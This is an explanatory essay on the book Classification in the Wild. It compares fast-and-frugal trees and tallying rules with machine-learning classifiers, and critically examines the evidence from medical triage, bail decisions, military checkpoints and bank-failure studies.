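# Classification in the Wild: Simple Transparent Rules Compared with Machine Learning

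## The book and how its classification rules work

*Classification in the Wild* is a book by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, Özgür Şimşek, Marcus Buckmann and Gerd Gigerenzer about classification, the task of putting a case into one of a fixed set of categories. For example, a doctor classifies a patient as being at high or low risk of a heart attack, and a regulator classifies a bank as likely or unlikely to fail. The book is dated 2020, but MIT Press published it in February 2021. At that time Katsikopoulos taught behavioural operations at Southampton Business School, Şimşek taught machine learning at the University of Bath, and Buckmann was a data analyst at the Bank of England. Gigerenzer, a psychologist, was director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and ran the Harding Center for Risk Literacy in Potsdam.

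Classification in the Wild is about heuristics, which are precisely stated rules that use few pieces of information, combine them simply and ignore the rest. The book opens with four real cases, then defines its rules in one chapter and explains how to build them from data in another. Two further chapters discuss the rules in relation to machine learning and the psychology of classification. The sixth chapter covers safety, including military checkpoints and the regulation of investment banks, and the seventh concludes. The book's main claim is that rules people can understand and apply themselves can be, and often are, as accurate as sophisticated machine learning algorithms. The broadest support for this claim is a comparison on 64 data sets.

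"In the wild" refers to situations where nobody can know all the possible outcomes or assign them reliable probabilities. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage drew a similar distinction between "small worlds" such as lotteries, where a person can calculate the best choice, and the "large world" in which people mostly live.

### Measuring how well a rule does

A cue, called a feature in machine learning, is a piece of information used to classify a case, such as a patient's age or blood test result. When there are two categories, two numbers describe a rule's performance. Sensitivity is the share of actual positive cases that the rule identifies as positive, and specificity is the share of actual negative cases that it identifies as negative. It is easy to score high on only one of them. For example, a hospital that classifies every patient as having a heart attack has a sensitivity of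 100% and a specificity of zero.

Both numbers can mislead if they come from the data that shaped the rule. A model overfits when it learns the accidents of past data, so that it fits the past well and predicts new cases badly. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, explain the problem with a standard decomposition of prediction error:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{irreducible error}$$

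Bias is the gap between a model's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change with the sample it learned from. A simple rule has few quantities to estimate, so its variance tends to be small, but its bias is usually larger than a flexible model's. The lower variance can outweigh the extra bias when there is little data, but usually not when there is plenty.

An out-of-sample test checks for overfitting by holding cases back from training. In ten-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. The held-back cases still come from the same population as the rest. An out-of-population test uses cases from elsewhere, such as a later period or another hospital. Gigerenzer has asked in lecture slides that researchers run this harder test as well. The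 concern extends beyond people who favour simple rules. Dominitz and Manski (2024), who approach machine learning from statistical decision theory, also argue that anyone building a predictive algorithm has to face the possibility that the future will differ from the past.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

Paramedics at a mass accident use a procedure named START to decide who needs treatment immediately and who can wait. They first check whether an injured person can walk. If so, treatment can wait. If not, they check breathing and then at most three other things, stopping as soon as one result shows whether treatment can wait.

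START is a fast-and-frugal tree. In *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011) define such a tree with *m* cues as having *m* + 1 exits, one at each cue before the last and two at the last. START has five cues, so it has six exits. A full tree with five cues would need 32 (2⁵), one for each combination of answers.

The definition does not specify which answer leads to the exit, so the designer can choose either one at each of the first *m* − 1 questions. Both answers to the last question end the process. A fixed order of *m* cues therefore allows 2^(*m*−1) exit structures, or four for three cues and sixteen for five.

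The best-known example comes from a 100-bed rural hospital. Green and Mehr (1997), in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, described a rule for patients with a suspected heart attack, who could go either to the coronary care unit or to a regular bed with heart monitoring. It has three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram (ECG) show a change in the ST segment, the stretch of the trace just after each heartbeat's main spike? If yes, coronary care unit. If no, continue.
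2. Is chest pain the patient's chief complaint? If no, regular bed. If yes, continue.
3. Is any other warning factor present, such as an earlier heart attack? If yes, coronary care unit. If no, regular bed.

Two invented patients show how the rules work. Patient A is short of breath and has no chest pain or history of heart trouble, but her ST segment is clearly raised, so she goes to the coronary care unit after the first question. Patient B's chief complaint is dizziness. He also mentions some pressure in his chest, has had a heart attack before, takes nitroglycerin for chest pain, and has inverted T waves (a later part of the ECG trace). Because his ST segment is normal, he moves on to the second question, which is about his chief complaint, and his answer sends him to a regular bed before his history is considered.

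### Tallying

The book's other family of rules is tallying. The user counts how many of *n* cues favour a category and chooses that category if the count reaches a threshold *k*. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) describes tallying as a special case of linear regression in which all the weights equal one.

Green and Mehr wrote a tally for the same decision. It covers seven factors: chest or left-arm pain, such pain as the chief complaint, an earlier heart attack, use of nitroglycerin, a flattened ST segment, a raised or lowered ST segment, and abnormal T waves. A patient with three or more goes to the coronary care unit, so *k* is 3 and *n* is 7. Patient A has one factor and gets a regular bed. Patient B has four and goes to coronary care. The other rule makes the opposite decision for each patient.

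That is the result of choosing the patients with some care. The two rules always agree when chest pain is the chief complaint. It adds two points to the tally, one for the pain and one for its being the main complaint, so any further factor brings the count to three. In the tree, any further factor likewise leads to coronary care. The rules can disagree only about patients with another chief complaint. For these patients, a single strong cue can decide the classification in the tree, whereas several weaker cues can add up in the tally.

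### What the hospital study tested

Green and Mehr designed their trial to test the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, not either rule. The instrument is a logistic regression that uses the seven factors to calculate a patient's probability of acute heart disease, from 4% with none of them to 90% with the most serious combination. In 1984 and 1985, the hospital's residents (doctors in training) had sent 90% of suspected cases to coronary care. Green presented this finding and the instrument at a departmental conference in November 1987. In alternate weeks for a year from July 1988, the residents had pocket cards listing the probabilities.

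The cards made no difference. Residents sent 17 of 30 patients (57%) to coronary care in weeks with the cards and 31 of 59 (53%) in weeks without. But the share had already dropped to 56% in the six months before the first card appeared, and by then the residents were about as accurate as the instrument at its best. When interviewed, they could remember the factors but not the probabilities. Green and Mehr suspected that the conference had taught the residents which cues to look at, and they wrote the tree and the tally to show that a doctor could match the regression without calculating anything. Both rules did as well as the instrument and the residents.

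Later papers from Gigerenzer's circle make stronger claims. Luan and colleagues say the tree was more accurate than the regression, and Wang and colleagues say it was also more accurate than the doctors. Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022), in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, rebuilt the tree question by question from the records of the 89 patients in the trial year, 15 of whom had heart attacks.

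| Rule | Patients sent to coronary care, of 89 | Heart attacks caught, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Send everyone | 89 | 15 |
| ST segment only | 33 | 13 |
| ST segment, then chest pain | 60 | 15 |
| Full three-question tree | about 50 | 15 |
| Residents in the trial year | 48 | 13 |

The data show at most that the tree did as well as the residents and the regression. Its lead over the residents was two patients, and with only 15 heart attacks, a single patient changes sensitivity by almost seven percentage points. The tree was also tested on the same 89 patients used to develop it, although the developers of the instrument had earlier picked its cues independently from 57 candidates. The regression was at some disadvantage because it predicts acute heart disease in general, while the study scored it only on heart attacks. Green and Mehr wrote that they could not rule out other explanations for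 the residents' improvement or say how far the findings would hold elsewhere.

### Where the exits go

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from statistics in the 1950s, separates how well a decision maker can tell two groups apart from the criterion, the amount of evidence the decision maker requires before raising an alarm. A single accuracy figure combines the two. Because the groups overlap, no criterion avoids all errors. A low or "liberal" criterion produces few misses and many false alarms, and a high or "conservative" one does the reverse.

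A fast-and-frugal tree has no visible criterion, only questions and exits. But it can be translated into one. Write a patient's answers to the three questions as ones and zeros, with 1 for the answer that points to danger, and let the first answer count 4 points, the second 2 and the third 1. The heart-attack tree sends a patient to coronary care exactly when the total is 3 or more. Patient A's raised ST segment already gives her 4. Patient B can reach only 1. Any fast-and-frugal tree for yes-or-no cues works in this way, because, as a theorem reported by Martignon and colleagues has it, a single profile of answers divides the cases it puts in one category from those it puts in the other. With the cues in the same order, the four possible exit structures amount to four thresholds on one scale. Luan and colleagues calculated the bias of each on the 89 patients:

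| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | Points needed for coronary care | Bias *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary care | Coronary care | 1 | −1.47 |
| Coronary care | Regular bed | 3 | −0.88 |
| Regular bed | Coronary care | 5 | −0.31 |
| Regular bed | Regular bed | 7 | 0.37 |

The measure *c* is −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)), where *z* converts a rate into standard-normal units. Negative values indicate a liberal bias. Both trees that can send patients to coronary care after the first question caught every heart attack. By Martignon and colleagues' counts, a tree that first assigns everyone without an ST change to a regular bed misses two of the 15 heart attacks at that question.

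Early exits matter more than late ones. Luan and colleagues proved that if two trees use the same cues in the same order, the one with an alarm exit where they first differ is at least as liberal as the other, whatever exits come later. A five-question tree with an alarm exit at the top and three all-clear exits below it is therefore at least as liberal as one with an all-clear exit at the top and three alarm exits below. The first tree raises the alarm for everyone who is positive on the first cue, while the second raises it for only some of those people and for nobody else.

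The trees in the first and last rows of the table are equivalent to tallying rules. A tree whose early exits all lead to the alarm raises it if at least one of the three cues is positive, and a tree whose early exits all lead to the all-clear raises it only if all three are positive. No tree of this kind can implement the tallying rule "any two out of three".

Which structure to choose depends on the cost of each error and on how common the condition is. In signal detection theory the best criterion, stated as the ratio by which the evidence must favour an alarm, is

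$$\beta = \frac{V(\text{correct all-clear}) - V(\text{false alarm})}{V(\text{hit}) - V(\text{miss})} \times \frac{P(\text{negative})}{P(\text{positive})}$$

where *V* is the value of an outcome and *P* the share of cases. Among the 89 patients the second fraction is 74/15, or about 5. A liberal tree is therefore justified if getting a heart-attack patient right is worth more than about five times as much as getting another patient right. Most doctors would presumably say that it is.

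### Building a rule from data

Building such a rule for a new problem means choosing where to cut numerical cues, in what order to check them, and where to put the exits. Buckmann and Şimşek, two of the book's authors, wrote ffcr, a free package for the statistics language R that makes these choices for trees and tallies. Its worked example uses 579 patients, 414 with liver disease and 165 without.

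The rules use yes-or-no cues, so numerical measurements such as blood tests must first be split at a cut-off. According to the documentation of *fftree*, the package's tree-building function, the user can choose the median or let the program search for the value that best separates the classes. The default measure of separation is Gini impurity, which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group in which a share *p* is ill. It is zero when all or none of the group is ill and highest when half is ill. Among the liver patients, cutting total bilirubin, a blood pigment that the liver clears, at 1.65 puts 213 patients above the cut-off, 91% of them ill, and 366 below it, about 60% of them ill. This lowers the impurity from about 0.41 for all the patients together to about 0.36, the average of the two groups weighted by size.

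Martignon and colleagues describe two methods for ordering the cues and choosing the exits that need only pencil and paper. Both start from a cue's positive validity (the share of cases with a positive cue that are truly positive) and its negative validity (the share of cases with a negative cue that are truly negative). The "MaxVal" method ranks cues by the higher of their two validities and puts the exit on that side. The "Zig-Zag" method alternates between positive and negative exits and takes the best remaining cue for each. Neither method accounts for how the cues depend on one another. This loses information, but it also avoids the variance that comes from estimating many dependencies from few cases.

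Mechanical methods need checking when one class is rare. In the heart data, the ST segment has a positive validity of 13/33 and a negative validity of 54/56. For chest pain, the values are 12/50 and 36/39. MaxVal would give both cues an exit to a regular bed, but only because most patients do not have heart attacks. If the ST question came first, two patients with heart attacks would go to a regular bed.

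The package offers three methods for training trees. The basic method can use each cue only once. The greedy method, which is the default, picks a question, sets aside the cases it classifies, and repeats the process on the remaining cases. Cross-entropy optimization, which the book calls the best-fit method, searches over whole rules by generating many at random, keeping the best, generating new ones that resemble them, and repeating. It often finds more accurate trees, but it takes more computation and isn't guaranteed to find the best one. For tallies, the package offers only the basic and cross-entropy methods.

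*Fast-and-frugal classification in R (ffcr)*, the package's introduction, prints the tree that the greedy method grows from the liver data. The tree classifies patients as ill if their bilirubin is above 1.65. It also classifies the remaining patients as ill if their alkaline phosphatase (an enzyme) is above 211.5. Of those still left, it classifies patients aged 25 or under as not ill and older ones as ill. The tree is right for 73% of the patients, only slightly more than the 71.5% (414 of 579) that answering "ill" every time would get right. It classifies only 27 people as healthy, so its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 12%.

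The tally in the same introduction predicts disease if at least one of four blood values crosses its cut-off. It classifies only 68% of the patients correctly, fewer than giving every patient the same answer would. But with a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 73%, it is more useful for telling ill patients from healthy ones. All these figures come from the data used to build the rules. The package can estimate performance on new cases by ten-fold cross-validation.

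Reweighting changes what the training method optimizes. If *p* is the share of ill patients, each ill patient gets the weight 1 − *p*, here 0.285, and each healthy one gets *p*, or 0.715. The two classes then have the same total weight, about 118 each. Under this weighting, always answering "ill" scores 50%, the tree 55% and the tally 70%. A tree trained with these weights has a much higher specificity. But the weights also make a false alarm count two and a half times as much as a missed illness, so a clinic more worried about missing sick patients would want different weights.

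Luan and colleagues simulated three-cue problems to compare trees with an ideal statistical model that combines all the evidence. When both had perfect knowledge of the cues, the ideal model was clearly better. Its *d*′, a measure of the ability to tell the two groups apart, averaged 2.37, compared with 1.94 for the trees. The trees used an average of 1.75 cues per case, while the ideal model used all three. When both had to learn from a sample, the ideal model did not overtake the trees until the sample reached 200 cases. The trees did nearly as well with 20 cases as with 2,000. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) found a similar pattern for simple heuristics more generally, including tallying. Most of them made much of their progress with only a few training cases.

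## Accuracy on data sets: simple rules against machine learning

*Classification in the Wild* compares fast-and-frugal trees and tallying with a machine-learning method, CART (classification and regression trees), on 64 classification tasks. Breiman and colleagues published CART in 1984. Each step in a CART tree also tests one cue, but both outcomes can lead to further tests, so the tree can branch into dozens of paths. The tasks had between 95 and 32,561 cases (median 904) and between 3 and 1,418 cues (median 19).

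On average, CART misclassified 20.4% of cases, while fast-and-frugal trees and tallying each misclassified 20.9%. Katsikopoulos and Canellas, who reprint the book's figure, note that CART did better on easy tasks, where error rates were low, and the simple rules did better on difficult ones.

This is a good result for rules that people can apply by hand, but CART is a modest benchmark. It builds a single tree, which its inventors intended people to be able to read. The reprinted figure has no results for three other common methods. Random forests build hundreds of trees, each from a random part of the data, and combine their votes. Support vector machines use the boundary, straight or curved, that separates two categories by the widest margin. Logistic regression weights every cue and converts the total into a probability.

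The figure also has no baseline. An average error of 21% is hard to interpret without the error rate of a rule that always chooses the more common category. In the liver example, such a rule did almost as well as the tree.

### Stronger opponents

Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) included random forests and support vector machines in a test in *FFTrees*, a paper that introduced a free software package for building fast-and-frugal trees. They took ten data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection that machine-learning researchers use for comparisons. For each data set, they trained every method on a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The trees could contain at most four questions.

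The score was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which giving every case the same answer earns only 0.50.

| Data set | Positive cases | Fast-and-frugal tree | CART | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiology | 10% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.72 | crashed |
| Yeast | 16% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Occupancy | 21% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
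| Arrhythmia | 29% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 | crashed |
| Dermatology | 31% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Breast | 35% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Contraception | 35% | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Credit | 45% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 46% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Voting | 61% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Mean | | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 (eight sets) |

On average, the trees tied with random forests and with a version of logistic regression that penalizes large weights. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.82. The support vector machine's lead is smaller than it looks, because its average leaves out the two data sets on which the program crashed. On the other eight, the trees averaged 0.85, and the support vector machine and random forests both averaged 0.86.

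The tie with random forests also depends heavily on one data set. The forest did better on seven of the ten, usually by two to four points, but fell 12 points behind on audiology, where positive cases are rarest. Part of that gap may arise because Phillips and colleagues built their trees to maximize balanced accuracy but ran the other methods on default settings. A forest that classifies a case as positive only when most of its trees do tends to miss a rare category, and a lower cut-off might have corrected this. *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014) discusses a known weakness of such comparisons, which is that researchers tune the method they propose and leave its rivals at a baseline configuration.

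The trees used an average of 1.76 cues per case and left 87% of the available information unused. Tests for a three-question heart disease tree would cost about $123 per patient, compared with about $300 for collecting every cue. But this performance came from a computer search over cut-offs and exit structures. In the same study, the pencil-and-paper methods described earlier produced longer trees and were less accurate, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.75 for Zig-Zag and 0.64 for MaxVal.

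Fernández-Delgado and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing 179 classifiers on 121 data sets and tuning most of those with adjustable settings. The most accurate, a random forest, classified 82.3% of cases correctly on average. A support vector machine averaged 81.8%, CART 74.0%, and a method that uses only the single best cue 63.3%. Always choosing the most common category averaged 49.2%.

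Simple rules roughly match CART, but random forests' eight-point lead over CART is not a reliable estimate of how far simple rules trail the best methods. Of the 121 data sets, 66 have more than two categories, and three have 100. A fast-and-frugal tree with four questions has only five exits, so it cannot assign cases to most of the categories in a 100-category task. On the ten two-category tasks that Phillips and colleagues used, the random forest's lead over CART was three points.

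Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, stayed closer to the kind of problem the book is about. They chose 22 two-category data sets from the UCI repository, leaving out tasks such as image recognition that a person could not plausibly learn to do from the given cues. Their rules were neither fast-and-frugal trees nor tallies but weighted checklists, which they built in three steps:

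1. Select a few cues by adding them one at a time to a regression.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those cues alone.
3. Rescale the weights and round them to small whole numbers.

Jung and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Checklists with at most five cues and weights between −3 and 3 had a mean AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regression with all the cues (38 on average). Rounding the weights lowered the AUC by less than one point. Random forests reached 92%. The checklists thus ranked about 13 pairs in 100 wrongly and the forests only 8, though Jung and colleagues describe the gap as smaller than one might have expected.

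The gap disappeared in Jung and colleagues' largest application, which used records of 165,000 nonviolent cases in which judges decided whether to release a defendant without bail before trial. Their checklist used only age and the number of earlier missed court dates. A 22-year-old gets 6 points for age and a 40-year-old gets 2. One missed date adds 6 points, two add 8 and three add 9. With a cut-off of 10.5, a 22-year-old with one missed date (12 points) has to post bail, while a 40-year-old with two (10 points) is released without bail.

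This rule would release 84% of defendants, compared with the judges' 69%, while the share who miss a court date would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 cues did no better. These figures are partly estimates, because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under the opposite decision. Jung and colleagues checked how much an unrecorded trait could distort them. A trait that doubled the odds of release, and doubled or halved the odds of a missed date, typically moved the estimated rate by half a percentage point.

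The choice of data sets and measure can also change which method does best. In *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) used 11 medical data sets with 62 to 768 cases and trained each method on 15%, 50% or 85% of the cases. Naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from all the cues as if they were independent within each category, was the most accurate at every training size. In the test by Phillips and colleagues, it came last, with a mean of 0.78.

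Woike and colleagues also found that the ranking of their nine tree-building methods depended on the performance measure. Some methods that scored poorly on the average of sensitivity and specificity did well on the percentage of correct classifications, because they tended to predict the more common category.

Woike and colleagues did not test CART, but Laskey and Martignon had done so in 2014 on the same 11 data sets. Woike and colleagues report that naive Bayes beat both CART and logistic regression at every training size in that study. A fast-and-frugal tree also beat CART and logistic regression when the methods learned from only 15% of the cases.

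Outside psychology, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, used fast-and-frugal trees to predict which parts of a program contain defects. They trained four-question trees on earlier versions of ten Java projects and tested them on a later version of each, an out-of-population test. The share of defective parts in the test versions ranged from 2% to 99%. The trees outperformed leading methods for defect prediction, but the procedure builds them to suit whatever score the user supplies, which may again have given them an advantage.

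All these comparisons predate *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), in which Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial data tables. It takes the known and new cases together and predicts the missing categories without separate training for each task. On tables with up to 10,000 cases, it did better in a few seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

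Most of the book's 64 tasks are in that size range, and simple rules should have their greatest advantage on small samples. TabPFN weakens the argument for that advantage because it does not have to learn everything from the sample. Hollmann and colleagues did not test fast-and-frugal trees or tallies, so the size of TabPFN's lead over these simple rules is unknown.

### Why simple rules come close

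The low variance of simple rules partly explains their accuracy. For comparison, Woike and colleagues included a method with very high variance, which stores every combination of answers in the training data and classifies a new patient by what happened to earlier patients with exactly the same answers. No method can be more accurate on the training data. But ten yes-or-no cues have 1,024 possible combinations, each needing its own estimate, while naive Bayes needs only 21 numbers. On new patients, naive Bayes was about five percentage points more accurate.

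The problem appears even with the three cues of the heart-attack tree. Only two of the 89 patients had a changed ST segment but neither chest pain as the chief complaint nor any other warning factor. Neither had a heart attack, so the memorizing method would send the next such patient to a regular bed, though two patients are very little evidence that this combination is safe. The tree groups these two with everyone else who had a changed ST segment. Because 13 of the 33 patients in that group had heart attacks, it sends the next one to coronary care.

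Random noise, where chance affects which category a case ends up in, makes this problem worse. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin, 2023) describes how flexible models generalize less well when data are noisier, so an analyst who checks performance on held-back cases will tend to choose a simpler class of models. Within that class, a larger share of the models perform almost equally well. This could help explain why the book's simple rules did better on difficult tasks. But a task can also be difficult because its cues interact in complicated ways, in which case a flexible model with enough data should be more accurate.

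Simple rules can benefit from their low variance because they are often not badly wrong on average. This is because one cue can matter more than all the later ones together. In the points version of the heart-attack tree, the first cue is worth 4 points and the other two are worth 2 and 1. With a threshold of 3 points, a positive first cue determines the decision regardless of the other cues. With a threshold of 5, a negative first cue does, because the other cues can add only 3 points.

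Weights of this kind are called noncompensatory. For cues in order of importance, the condition is

$$w_i > \sum_{k>i} w_k$$

so each weight must exceed the sum of all the weights after it. Every fast-and-frugal tree matches a linear rule of this kind, and Woike and colleagues restate a proof that the reverse also holds: every linear rule with noncompensatory weights has a matching tree. If the best linear rule for a task has weights like these, a tree can match it while using fewer cues.

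Changing the weights to 4, 3 and 2 breaks the equivalence, because the second and third cues now add up to 5 and can outweigh the first. With a threshold of 5, the linear rule becomes the tally "any two out of three", which a tree cannot represent. Tallying is the natural choice when cues are about equally important.

Simulations also suggest that the two families suit different tasks. Woike and colleagues describe earlier work in which simulated investors judged business plans. When all the cues were equally valid, equal weighting beat both CART and logistic regression, and the fast-and-frugal tree did very badly. When the validity of the cues fell steeply from one to the next, the tree beat every other method. Phillips and colleagues likewise warn against using trees when many weak cues predict well only in combination. So although the two families had the same average error across the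 64 tasks, one may be more accurate than the other on a particular task.

Classification is also forgiving of rough scores. A model can misjudge a patient's risk considerably and still put the patient on the right side of a cut-off. Jung and colleagues worked out how much accuracy is lost when a simple rule acts like a full model with random noise added to its scores:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{simple}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{full}})}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

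Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the full model's scores within each category. If the full model has an AUC of 0.90, noise with half the variance of the scores lowers it to about 0.85, and noise with equal variance lowers it to about 0.82. Jung and colleagues call the performance comparable up to equal variance, though the share of wrongly ranked pairs rises from 10% to about 18%. The formula assumes that the scores in both categories are normally distributed with the same spread, and that the simple rule's errors are random. A rule that leaves out an important cue could err systematically for one group of cases.

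There is clearer evidence of how often real tasks favour a one-cue-at-a-time rule for a related problem, deciding which of two objects ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more people. The take-the-best heuristic checks cues in order of validity and decides using the first cue that differs between the objects. Wang and colleagues report an analysis by Şimşek of 51 natural data sets. In half of them, take-the-best was guaranteed to agree with a linear rule on more than 90% of the decisions. Such agreement arises partly from noncompensatory weights and partly because one object is often at least as good as the other on every cue and better on some, so any sensible rule would choose it.

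There is no equivalent figure for fast-and-frugal trees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know less about the conditions that favour these trees than about those that favour take-the-best. They suspect that steeply falling weights and overlapping cues matter for both, but call this speculation. They say it is hard to find out because researchers score classification in many different ways and have not agreed on a standard model to compare the trees with.

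## Evidence from real decisions and changing conditions

*Classification in the Wild* also argues from rules for particular decisions, such as whether to grant bail or to fire on an approaching car. Some of these rules predict what a magistrate will decide, while others are for soldiers to use in making their own decisions. If a rule predicts magistrates' decisions accurately, that is no evidence that anyone should follow it.

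### Bail decisions in London

English law lists the factors magistrates should consider when a defendant asks for bail, including the seriousness of the offence, the defendant's record and the strength of the prosecution's case, but it does not specify how to combine them. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared two models of how magistrates make these decisions. According to Katsikopoulos and Canellas, Dhami observed several hundred hearings in two London courts, fitted the models to half of the cases and tested them on the other half. A model that weighted and added 25 cues predicted 79% of the decisions, and a simple rule with three cues predicted 89%.

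One such rule is a fast-and-frugal tree that predicts bail only if the prosecution has agreed to it, the police have imposed no conditions and no earlier court has imposed any. None of these cues describes the offence or the defendant. Dhami concluded that the magistrates were "passing the buck", and found that the earlier decisions they relied on were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. Katsikopoulos and Canellas suggest that magistrates are protecting themselves. A magistrate can be proved wrong if a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

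The 89% therefore measures how well the tree predicts magistrates' decisions, not how well it predicts which defendants would offend. A court that adopted the tree would repeat whatever mistakes the magistrates made. The figure also doesn't show that magistrates ask the three questions in order. Both early exits lead to the same decision, so this tree is equivalent to a tally and gives the same result in any order.

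In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) report the psychologist Arndt Bröder's objection that Dhami's comparison allowed the number of cues to vary in the simple rule but required the weighted model to use all of them. Leiser and Schatzberg let the number vary in both models and tested them on 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges. They divided the sentences into a harsher and a milder half, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best versions of both models were right only about 60% of the time, with no significant difference between them. But the simple rule needed fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted model needed between six and nine when the number could vary.

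The judges were choosing punishments, so this was not an exact replication. They also had no earlier bail decision to copy, which may be why no model predicted their decisions well. The two judges responded to different cues. How well a cue predicted one judge's sentences had almost no correlation with how well it predicted the other's.

### A tree for military checkpoints

Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, designed a tree to prescribe decisions. Soldiers at checkpoints, in convoys and on patrol have to judge whether an approaching vehicle carries a suicide attacker. NATO's guidelines list five steps of increasing force, from shouting to destroying the vehicle, but give little guidance on when to move to the next one. Keller and Katsikopoulos interviewed German military instructors and soldiers with combat experience, and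 arrived at three questions:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If yes, treat it as non-hostile. If no, continue.
2. Does the vehicle slow down, stop or move away when signalled? If no, treat it as hostile. If yes, continue.
3. Is there another sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If yes, treat it as hostile. If no, treat it as non-hostile.

The first question comes from the attackers' incentives. Insurgents have few suicide attackers and would waste one by putting two in the same car.

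Keller and Katsikopoulos then applied the finished tree to 1,060 leaked incident reports from Afghanistan, covering 2004 to 2009. Seven reports described successful suicide attacks. In the other 1,053 incidents the people in the vehicles were not hostile, but soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. The soldiers had in effect used a single cue, whether the vehicle complied. They almost always increased force when it did not, and stopped when it did.

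| Non-hostile vehicles | Number | Tree classifies as hostile | Actual civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one occupant | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| One occupant, not complying | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| One occupant, complying, no other sign | 85 | 0 | 8 |
| One occupant, complying, another sign | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 1,053 | 78 | 204 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties from 204 to 78, or by more than 60%. But 78 is the number of vehicles the tree wrongly classifies as hostile. The estimate counts one casualty for each of these and none for any vehicle the tree clears.

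The first assumption is pessimistic, since the soldiers hurt only 10 people in the 74 incidents with a lone driver who did not comply. The second is optimistic, because soldiers still have to stop a car that ignores them, even if they think it is harmless, and Keller and Katsikopoulos would allow warning shots in such cases. The 733 reported incidents that went no further than warning shots caused 33 casualties. At that rate, the 975 vehicles that the tree clears would produce about 44 casualties. Adding these to the 78 gives 122, a reduction of 40%.

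The tree's specificity is 93% (975 of 1,053), but its sensitivity cannot be calculated because the reports of the seven attacks do not record whether the vehicles complied or showed other signs of a threat. All seven attackers were alone, so the tree's first question would not have cleared any of them. Attackers who learned about the tree could travel in pairs to be cleared, but Keller and Katsikopoulos reply that the tree could then be adapted.

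A machine-learning method such as CART, trained only on the 1,053 harmless vehicles, would learn to classify every vehicle as harmless. The simple tree could use knowledge that was missing from the data, an advantage separate from its simplicity. Soldiers' own decisions can also follow few cues. In *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making*, Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson (2020) used three cues to predict around 80% of British Army experts' infantry decisions. Like the bail study, theirs did not measure whether the experts' choices were good.

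Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe an experiment in which people applied a simple rule to real cases. Snook, Taylor and Bennell asked 215 students and their guardians to estimate where serial murderers lived from the locations of three of their crimes. Some participants learned that most offenders live inside a circle whose diameter is the distance between the two crimes furthest apart. These participants did better than those without a rule, and about as well as CrimeStat, a computer program for the task. The experiment shows that laypeople can learn and apply the rule, at least on paper maps.

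### Bank failures and elections

Bank regulation is harder to study because few large banks fail. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, found that simple methods for calculating how much capital banks need can do better than complex ones, especially when data are limited. They also developed a fast-and-frugal tree for identifying banks at risk of failure, with help from economists at the Bank of England. Keller and Katsikopoulos report that none of 20 versions of logistic regression using the same economic indicators outperformed the tree. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues published a journal version under the same title in 2021.

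The tree predicts bank failure and is intended to help regulators decide which banks need attention. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) describe the comparison as an out-of-sample test on the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis. If the banks used to build and test the tree came from that crisis, the test does not show that the same indicators and cut-offs would work in a crisis with different causes.

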